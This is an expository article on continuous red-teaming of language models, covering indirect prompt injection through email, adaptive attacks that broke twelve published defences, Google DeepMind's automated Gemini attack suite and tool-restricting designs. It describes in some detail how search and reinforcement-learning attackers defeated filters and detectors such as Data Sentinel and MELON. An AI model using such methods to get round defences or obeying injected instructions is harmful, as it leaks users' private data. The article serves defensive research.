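# Continuous Red-Teaming of Deployed Language Models and the Mixed Teams That Do It

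## Red-teaming a language model: terms and the case for repeating it

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission, to find its faults before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to United States military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. The red team played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists later adopted the method and the name, and organisations now pay red teams to break into their networks. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use red-teaming to learn what an attacker could make their models say or do. Continuous red-teaming repeats this testing throughout a system's life, after each change and as new attacks appear.

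Two papers from 2022 set out the main ways to red-team language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind used one model to attack another, an approach now known as automated red-teaming. The attacking model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) marked the answers. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test by hand. The researchers then trained the attacking model to provoke such replies more often. Its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because it had learned to rely on a single trick.

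In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly and collected 38,961 attacks. The team used some of those conversations to train later models to resist similar attacks, which is the idea behind adversarial training. Of the four types of model tested, only those trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

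### One hostile email

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, a language model that reads the inbox, answers questions about it and can send messages. The deployment consists of the model, the company's instructions to it, the filters around it, the mailbox and the tool that sends mail. Because the model can act through that tool, it counts as an agent. An employee who coaxes the assistant into writing something its developer forbids has carried out a jailbreak.

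The employer probably has more to fear from outsiders. A stranger sends an ordinary-looking email containing a request meant for the assistant. When the employee later asks, as usual, for a summary of the day's mail, the system gives the model the stranger's text along with the employee's question. The model then carries out the stranger's request, perhaps by sending a confidential figure to an outside address. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) gave an early description of this attack, called indirect prompt injection. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a later demonstration on a commercial product, in which the security group Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

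Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection for good because databases handle commands and data differently and software can keep the two separate. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight. Both measures help, but neither creates a firm boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

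Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The rate depends on how that goal is defined. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant much like the one above. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of these made the assistant call its email tool, and about 3,000 of those also escaped the defences in place. The success rate is therefore about 14% or about 1.4%, depending on whether detected attacks count.

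Measured attack success also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had eight automatic evaluators score the same 1,040 responses from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. A human annotator put the models at 4.2% and 5.0%. Those labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point, but the spread among evaluators is a good reason to distrust comparisons between studies that used different judges. Published rates for indirect injection also vary. *LivePI* (2026) reports success rates of 2% to 20% for attacks by email, depending on the model, and *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% when a language model judges the runs but 15.4% under a fixed set of checks.

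### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is usually a fixed list of known attacks, run unchanged against every system. It is easy to repeat and allows comparison, whereas red-teamers look for new attacks. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that a developer can patch a model against the prompts in a public benchmark, so a perfect score shows little, although a low score does reveal weaknesses. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of attacks in existing benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but 32% of the prompts they replayed from their contest did. Those prompts came from people who had studied live defences, so the 32% figure is little guide to how often an average hostile email would work.

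A penetration test is closer to red-teaming. Hired testers try to break into a computer system with its owner's knowledge. Red teams in computer security also surprise and deceive staff. With language models, the larger difference is what counts as a fault. NVIDIA separates security red-teaming, which looks for breaches such as stolen data, from content red-teaming, which looks for unwanted output such as biased statements or instructions for crime. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice might well pass a conventional penetration test, because the advice doesn't give anyone access to the network.

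### Why test more than once

The case for continuous testing starts from the claim that nobody can list all the possible inputs. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", and their data support this. Their models had learned to write computer code, yet they saw no requests for malicious code among nearly 39,000 attacks. Similarly, David C argues that an attacker can always rephrase a request that a filter blocks.

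It doesn't follow that a finite test is worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result is worth. If a harm turns up in one answer in a hundred, 299 independent prompts will miss it less than 5% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. Rare harms are another matter. Let p₁ be a worrying rate of harm, p₀ an acceptable one, and n the number of prompts. A run without a single failure multiplies the odds that the worrying rate is the true one by

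[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If p₁ is one in a thousand, p₀ is half that, and there are 520 prompts, the result is 0.77, which barely changes anyone's opinion. If p₁ is one in a hundred thousand and p₀ is again half that, it takes roughly 139,000 clean prompts just to halve the odds.

The calculation treats prompts as random draws, but attackers search for the rare inputs that make a model fail. Kaur extends the formula to skilled attackers and finds that each of their attempts gives much more evidence. If a method of attack breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, one failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-a-thousand case. These percentages are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real team. The argument still supports using better attackers rather than longer lists of prompts, but it doesn't yet give a reason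 to repeat the testing.

One reason to repeat red-teaming is that the system changes. Developers update the model, rewrite its instructions, add documents for it to search and connect new tools, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence may weaken after any of these changes. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no test of a model's answers, however extensive, can guarantee its behaviour after further training. They also trained models to pass standard safety tests and then turn harmful after one small update on harmless data. The models did so, which shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

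*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, provides better evidence on ordinary updates. Franco ran automated jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models and counted a jailbreak as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
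|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated search, using the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5.1 succeeded Fable 5 and did worse on both attacks that Franco ran against all three models. An operator who had tested Fable 5 and then switched to Fable 5.1 without retesting would have relied on a reassuring result that no longer held. Fable 5.1 did improve on child-safety requests, where the success rate of repeated search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of its worse results on the two attacks, so Franco is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

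Much of the checking after an update can be routine. A regression test is a past failure that the team reruns after every change. *RADE* (2026) recommends running a set of these tests together with fresh cases, and measuring the share of requests that get a different kind of response from the new version, such as an answer where the old version declined. This measure misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is more harmful, so someone still has to read the responses.

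The remaining premise is that attackers learn. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. In the table, fixed disguises almost never worked, while attacks that used the model's replies worked dozens of times more often. The contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues included one break-fix cycle, in which a team attacks a system, repairs it and attacks it again. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened their defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Some attacks still succeeded in the second phase, though fewer than in the first, which had also drawn about four times as many submissions. Researchers have also used adaptive attacks against published defences, and the next section covers the results. *CART* (2026) presents an automated attacker that uses the results of each round to decide which kinds of harm to probe next, within a fixed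 budget.

### Why mix the team

Mixed-discipline teams join security engineers with people from fields such as medicine, psychology or linguistics. The argument for them rests on the claim that some harms are visible only to people with the right knowledge, language or experience. This is separate from the argument for repeated testing, because a reader could accept it and still think one round is enough.

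Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether crowdworkers who asked a model for instructions on making bombs or drugs could tell a working recipe from a useless one. When several people rated the same 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Wan and colleagues noticed the same limit during their own labelling. An annotator who programs can judge whether a piece of code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Language is another gap, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on GPT-4 in languages that had little training data and that its safety training had not covered.

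None of this proves that specialists would do better. The low agreement may be due as much to the question as to a lack of expertise, since Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and experts disagree too. The missing code attacks are the best argument for including specialists on the team, even if having a doctor or lawyer review the transcripts afterwards might cost far less. Reviewers can judge only the attacks that somebody tried, and Ganguli's team suspected that more domain experts might have tried code attacks.

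### Cost, and the alternative of limiting the system

Human attackers cost money. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, pay for the whole collection comes to roughly $58,000 to $74,000. Physicians and security engineers charge much more, and a continuous programme has to pay them again after each release. Automation costs less, but it isn't free. Franco, for example, abandoned one of the planned campaigns against Fable 5.1 after the credits ran out.

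Repeated red-teaming may also find less over time. In Franco's repeated searches against Fable 5, the first step produced 247 of the 477 successes, and later steps added progressively less. But that pattern concerns extra effort on a single request, and a new model or tool can make easy successes possible again. Repetition by the attackers may be harder to fix, because a programme can run every week and still test little that is new. The DeepMind model kept returning to the topic of invisibility, and some of Anthropic's crowdworkers repeatedly filled in the same template to finish more paid tasks.

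The most serious doubt is whether to spend the money on testing at all. David C argues that designers should assume the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and should use ordinary software rules that do not depend on the model's judgement to restrict what it can then do. For example, while the email assistant is reading a stranger's message, it should have no more power than the company would give that stranger. The hostile email may still fool the model, but it achieves much less if the model has no tool for sending mail. If the remaining risk is too great, David C says the task may not suit a language model.

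Restricting an assistant's tools seems a better first use of a small budget than testing when the threat is indirect prompt injection. The restrictions make the assistant less useful, for example by preventing it from sending mail while it reads mail, and they do little against jailbreaks, where the harm is often in the text itself. Testing is still valuable even if it doesn't find every fault, because it can make attacks more expensive to mount, as Microsoft's red team has argued. It is also needed to check that the restrictions hold. Copilot already had filters and limits on outside connections when Aim Labs attacked it with an email that got through all of them.

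## Twelve published defences attacked again in 2025

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Earlier that year, Zhan and colleagues had attacked eight defences against indirect prompt injection and beaten each of them more than half the time, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts. The October study added jailbreak defences and a contest for human attackers.

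### How a weak defence passes a fixed test

NVIDIA's warning that developers can patch a model against a public benchmark applies to defences too. Developers often build a defence using the same well-known attacks that appear in its static test set, or similar ones, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence stops those attacks.

Some developers do run automated attacks, but Nasr and colleagues found that they tend to reuse a general-purpose method from an earlier paper, unchanged and with little computing power. The details of an attack can greatly affect its success. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to break off when it starts producing harmful text. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% success against both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation.

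Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a trial of several defences on selected cases from existing benchmarks. No attack succeeded even without a defence, so these cases could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 17.5% against a model trained to resist injection, and 20% against MELON, one of the defences in the October study.

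### The attack loop

All the attacks in the October study use versions of the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores the system's response to each by how close it came to the attacker's goal, selects the most promising texts and updates the method that produces the next ones. A static test scores the responses to a fixed set of texts but does not use those scores to produce new ones.

Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal weights to calculate which changes in wording would make the desired reply more likely. They need full access to the model, and they are unreliable because text is made of separate words and word fragments, so it can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. One standard method uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to produce a suffix of 20 word fragments.

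The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second language model as the attacker. In each session, this model wrote a text, received the defended system's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 sessions on each case, and the researchers adjusted its weights to favour what had scored well. Against one defence, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without being a real attack, so the researchers checked successes by hand.

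Search revises a pool of candidate texts without changing the attacking model's weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising candidates, eight at a time, and a critic model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each search could send up to 800 queries to the target. Human attackers follow the same loop when they read the system's reply and rewrite their text.

### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching

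Both defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so it is the last thing the model reads. The researchers tested both on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks while the text its tools return contains hostile instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each cell below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack, followed by the rate for search.

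| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

Among models that the fixed attack could beat at all, its lowest success rate against either defence was 1%, with Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injection. Search raised that rate to 99%. GPT-5 Mini resisted search best, yet it also shows the problem with fixed tests most clearly. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no defence, but search succeeded in 75% of cases.

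Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these attacks, because the malicious action appears necessary to fulfil that request.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. GPT-5 Mini may be an exception, since the success rate of search fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. The drop could be chance, because the researchers did not restart failed searches and results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

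### The other ten defences

RPO also works through the prompt, using optimisation to find wording that blocks known jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded every time against the first two. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but search attacks reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues see a parallel with image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Searching for new attacks throughout training did work there, but it protected only against the types of attack used in the search.

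Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that look for hostile text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and between 90% and 94% against the others. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate mail. PIGuard stopped more attacks, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and still let 90% of the attacks through.

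Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the key sits in the same input as the hostile text, so an attack can get the model to return the key and also carry out the attacker's task. The October study bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and again with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. Search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any knowledge of the defence. With full knowledge it reached 95%, using texts that told the agent to behave differently when the task was a summary.

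These figures can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers mostly followed each original paper's procedure, so success against Circuit Breakers means getting a harmful answer, while success against StruQ means getting the model to print a set phrase. They also chose, for each defence, the attack they thought most likely to work.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all of the challenges. Contestants wrote text to plant in a tool's output, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Shorter attacks earned more points.

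The researchers also ran their search on 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This favours the crowd, because it compares up to several hundred people with one run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

A defence that somebody eventually beats may still stop most attempts. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants differed in skill and had a reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked, so these rates are only a rough guide.

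### From one bad test to constant testing

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. The attackers' search could also use each filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company's assistant would not normally see. But successful attacks needed little of the available computing power. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries, and the highest median for any pairing of model and defence was 110. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own copy of a commercial assistant before sending a hostile email.

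Other researchers have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged across several defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model when the attacks adapted, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model.

The October study shows that weak tests give misleading results. One strong test before publication would probably have shown that most of these defences fail, so the study mainly supports better testing. Justifying constant testing would also call for evidence that a strong test's result can go out of date even when the system hasn't changed.

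*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind attacker made up of sixteen agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. The researchers ran it on 100 artificial scenarios, changing the model behind the attacking agents while keeping each defending model fixed. The table shows how often attacks succeeded within 150 queries.

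| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

A team that tested Gemini 4 Argon with either Flash model as the attacker would have recorded no successes. With Gemini 4 Argon attacking the same unchanged model, 13% of attacks succeeded, and 34% did when the agents could use their full budget of 320 queries. Teams therefore have good reason to retest whenever a more capable attacking model appears, even if the deployment has stayed the same.

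The percentages don't describe Gemini as customers use it. The researchers switched off the protections outside the model. The attacker's goals were harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor, so an ability to recognise danger would not help a model resist them. The next section covers Google DeepMind's routine adaptive testing of Gemini.

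Adaptive testing may also be getting easier. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how AI coding assistants read the code of three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Attackers can use the same assistants against any defence whose code is public.

### Repairing a broken defence

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) accept the result in the revised version of *Meta-SecAlign*, writing that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. *PISmith* (2026) confirms the vulnerability with a different attacker, trained on only 100 examples. Across 13 benchmarks, this attacker beat the smaller Meta-SecAlign model 87% of the time on the first try and almost always within ten tries.

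Two of Meta-SecAlign's developers then helped build a replacement with Chawin Sitawarin, who had written the search attack for the October study. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace the failure to two faults in the training. The old method penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, even on inputs containing an injection, where the original behaviour was the problem. The new method aims for

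P_new(answer | input with injection) = P_old(answer | same input without injection)

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after training. The trained model should therefore respond to a poisoned email as the original model would have responded to a clean one.

The other fault was that Meta-SecAlign was trained only on weak, fixed attacks. The new training searches through 240 candidate attacks for each example and uses the strongest. This adversarial training took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a small model. The team then reused these attacks to train a larger model.

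Meta-SecAlign's training had cut the larger model's failures from 26.9% to 2.2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but only from 81.3% to 78.8% under up to 800 adaptive attempts per case. The new training reduced the 78.8% to 8.8%, with little change in performance on ordinary tasks. So a break-fix cycle can produce a large improvement. But the developers tested their own repair, as they had with Meta-SecAlign, and the results from Google DeepMind suggest that a stronger attacking model could well succeed in more than 8.8% of cases.

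### Limiting what the agent can do

The other option, which David C recommends, is to limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs that track where information came from, restrict tool use by rule, or isolate untrusted text from the agent's decisions.

A system called CaMeL combines these ideas. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data and checks a set of rules before any tool acts on it. If an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the program contains no step for sending mail, and a hostile email can't add one because the program was written before the email was read. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar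 designs out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They also noted that such designs suit only some tasks.

It is unclear how much less useful CaMeL makes an agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from CaMeL's developers, in which the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also made the agent process nearly three times as much text. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that only 27.5% of tasks were completed and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. In the reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules switched on, but the agent's usefulness collapsed. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded on one model.

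Differences in setup may explain part of the spread. CaMeL has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of what each tool returns to perform reasonably well.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user wants the assistant to read a stranger's email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the email has to influence what the assistant does. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. Controlling the assistant's tools also doesn't prevent a hostile document from producing a misleading summary.

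Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guideline. Until models can reliably resist injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under this rule, an email assistant that reads strangers' messages and the user's inbox would need a person's approval to write to anyone outside a trusted list. Meta also makes PromptGuard, one of the twelve broken defences, but it didn't present the rule as a reply to the October study.

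Fixed software checks work best when the thing to prevent is easy to specify. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence arrangements. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user received it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. It's much harder to write a check that recognises every harmful email an assistant might send.

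Most of the evidence for these designs comes from static tests, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, so it has the same weakness as the original evidence for the twelve defences. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

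The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. They used only one attack template, against a weak model, and they suspect that disguising the malicious request also made the agent less likely to act on it. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions Progent already permits, which is the obvious thing for an attacker who knows the rules to try next.

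## Google DeepMind's standing attack suite for Gemini

Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The attacks all use indirect prompt injection and adapt to the model's responses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how they work and what the company learned from them.

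Attack methods improve, so a success rate measured last year with last year's attacks isn't comparable with one measured today. Keeping old versions in the test lets the team run the same methods against both old and new models, so it can tell whether the new model is harder to attack.

### Why the testing had to be automatic

Google DeepMind (2025), in a summary of the work, calls searching for these weaknesses by hand "slow and inefficient", especially as models change quickly. A human tester writes a hostile text, reads the reply and revises the text. By the time an attack works reliably, the developers may have a new version of the model, forcing the tester to start again.

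Random variation makes the problem worse. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same email may fool Gemini on one run and fail on the next. One success proves that an attack can work but is weak evidence of how often it will. Suppose an attack succeeds 45% of the time against one version and 55% against the next. A tester would need nearly 400 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

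The suite has four attack methods. Testing one finished text from each method on 500 conversations takes 2,000 responses, for one scenario and one version of the model. Searching for those texts takes many more. Few companies could pay people to do this for every new version.

People still have to decide what the software should test for. This suite tests only for leaks of private information, so automation can handle the volume of testing but does not replace a mixed-discipline team.

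### One test, step by step

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a basic scenario that resembles the earlier email assistant example. An agent can read and send email for a user. The researchers give it a synthetic conversation in which the user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and ends by asking for a summary of the latest email.

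The attacker wrote that email, which contains an instruction to send the private information to an address the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent calls its email tool and sends the information there, and fails if the agent only summarises the message.

This definition makes scoring easy. The researchers know the secret and the attacker's address, so ordinary software can check whether a tool call contains both. They don't need a judge model, so they avoid the disagreements that Wan and colleagues found among automatic evaluators. But the measure is narrow, and an agent that followed an instruction in the email to give the user a false summary would pass.

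The attacker doesn't know what the user and the agent have discussed, so a useful hostile email has to work across many conversations. The researchers therefore developed each email on one set of conversations and scored it on a separate set. They prepared 2,000 prompts for each scenario and used 500 examples for the final test.

The attacker's objective can be written as

maximise over t:  E_c [ Pr( M(c, u, t) = send(a, s_c) ) ]

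Here t is the text the attacker plants, the only thing the attacker controls. In a conversation c between the user and the agent, s_c is the secret and u is the user's last request. M is the model, which receives the conversation, the request and the planted text, and send(a, s_c) is a tool call that sends the secret to the attacker's address, a. The model's output varies from run to run, so Pr is the probability that it makes that call. E_c is the average over all the conversations the attacker might meet.

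The score is an average over conversations because the attacker must choose the text t before knowing the conversation c. A text that always works in one conversation and never in the others scores badly. The researchers can't test every possible conversation, so they estimate the average from the share of 500 test examples in which the secret gets out. With 500 examples, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for which conversations were sampled. A new search might find a better or worse text, which could change the result by much more.

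### Four ways to write the hostile text

In the Actor Critic method, an attacking language model proposes a text and the researchers pass it to Gemini. They measure the probability of the tool call the attack is meant to trigger, and the attacking model uses that score to improve the text. The score shows progress even when every attempt fails, because the probability can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without any visible change in Gemini's replies.

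Beam Search uses the same kind of score but doesn't try to persuade. It starts with a blunt request for the secret and adds random word fragments to the end. It keeps fragments that make the tool call more likely and replaces those that don't. The finished text may look like nonsense to a person.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, is a jailbreak method that Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2024 and Google adapted for prompt injection. An attacking model writes several variations on a text, drops the weakest and writes new variations on the rest. TAP uses only Gemini's written output, not its probabilities, so it is the closest of these methods to what a stranger could do with a commercial assistant. The fourth method, Linear Generation, also has a language model write candidate texts, but without TAP's branching search.

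Using several attack methods helps the team avoid judging a model robust just because one method is weak. Random fragments might fail against a model when a polite, plausible request would succeed. OpenAI instead trains its attacking models by reinforcement learning, which the next section covers.

### Results for Gemini 2.0, with and without added defences

Against Gemini 2.0 with no added defences, at least one of the four attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting the researchers tried. The highest rate is the relevant one because an attacker can use whichever method works best.

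The researchers then added defences and tested each one twice. They first replayed hostile texts developed against the undefended model, then ran the attack methods again with the defence in place.

Several defences did well in the static test, but Google DeepMind reports that Spotlighting and self-reflection, in which the model checks its own behaviour for signs of manipulation, became much less effective under adaptive attack. The company warned that testing only against static attacks gives a false sense of security. Nasr and colleagues reached the same conclusion five months later after testing twelve defences.

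The team ran these comparisons in only one setting, a calendar scenario in plain text with a passport number as the secret. The ranking of the defences could change with another tool or another kind of secret.

### What training did for Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind also used the suite's successful attacks for adversarial training, in which Gemini learned to ignore the hostile text and carry out the user's original request. Gemini 2.5 was the first model family to show the results. The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, and Google DeepMind reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

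This large improvement shows an advantage of a permanent attack suite over a one-off audit, since the same software finds the failures, supplies the training examples and measures the next version. But Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in more than its security training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from that training.

A rate of 42.1% is also far too high for an agent that reads strangers' email without other protection. Attacks can succeed even more often, as the search attack in the October study beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. Nasr and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they could write a new text for each case, while Google DeepMind's attacker has to write a single text that works in conversations it has never seen. An attacker who knows a good deal about one victim falls somewhere between the two.

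Training against these four methods may leave the model open to a fifth method, as with the earlier defences for image recognition. The obvious remedy is to use outside attackers and new attack methods, and later work at Google has used both.

### Capability and security

One of the paper's lessons is that more capable models aren't automatically safer. They may be better at spotting tricks, but they also follow instructions more reliably, including complicated ones buried in long documents. That reliability is a large part of what makes them useful, and a hostile email exploits it. A weak model may fail to carry out the attacker's request because it misreads it or fills in the tool call wrongly, and that failure counts as resistance in the test. When the next version no longer makes those mistakes, the attack success rate can rise even if the model's judgement hasn't changed.

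Resistance also doesn't rise steadily from one version to the next. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack about as well as Gemini 3.7 Flash, while Gemini 4 Argon did far better than both.

None of this proves that capability makes models less secure. By Gemini 4, Google had been training its models against injection for more than a year, so outsiders can't separate the effect of that training from that of general ability.

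### From the model to the product

The tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* cover the model alone. In Gmail, the software around Gemini also protects users, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes that protection as a separate product strategy. The 42.1% therefore indicates how much protection the surrounding software has to provide, not the chance that a hostile email will steal a customer's passport number.

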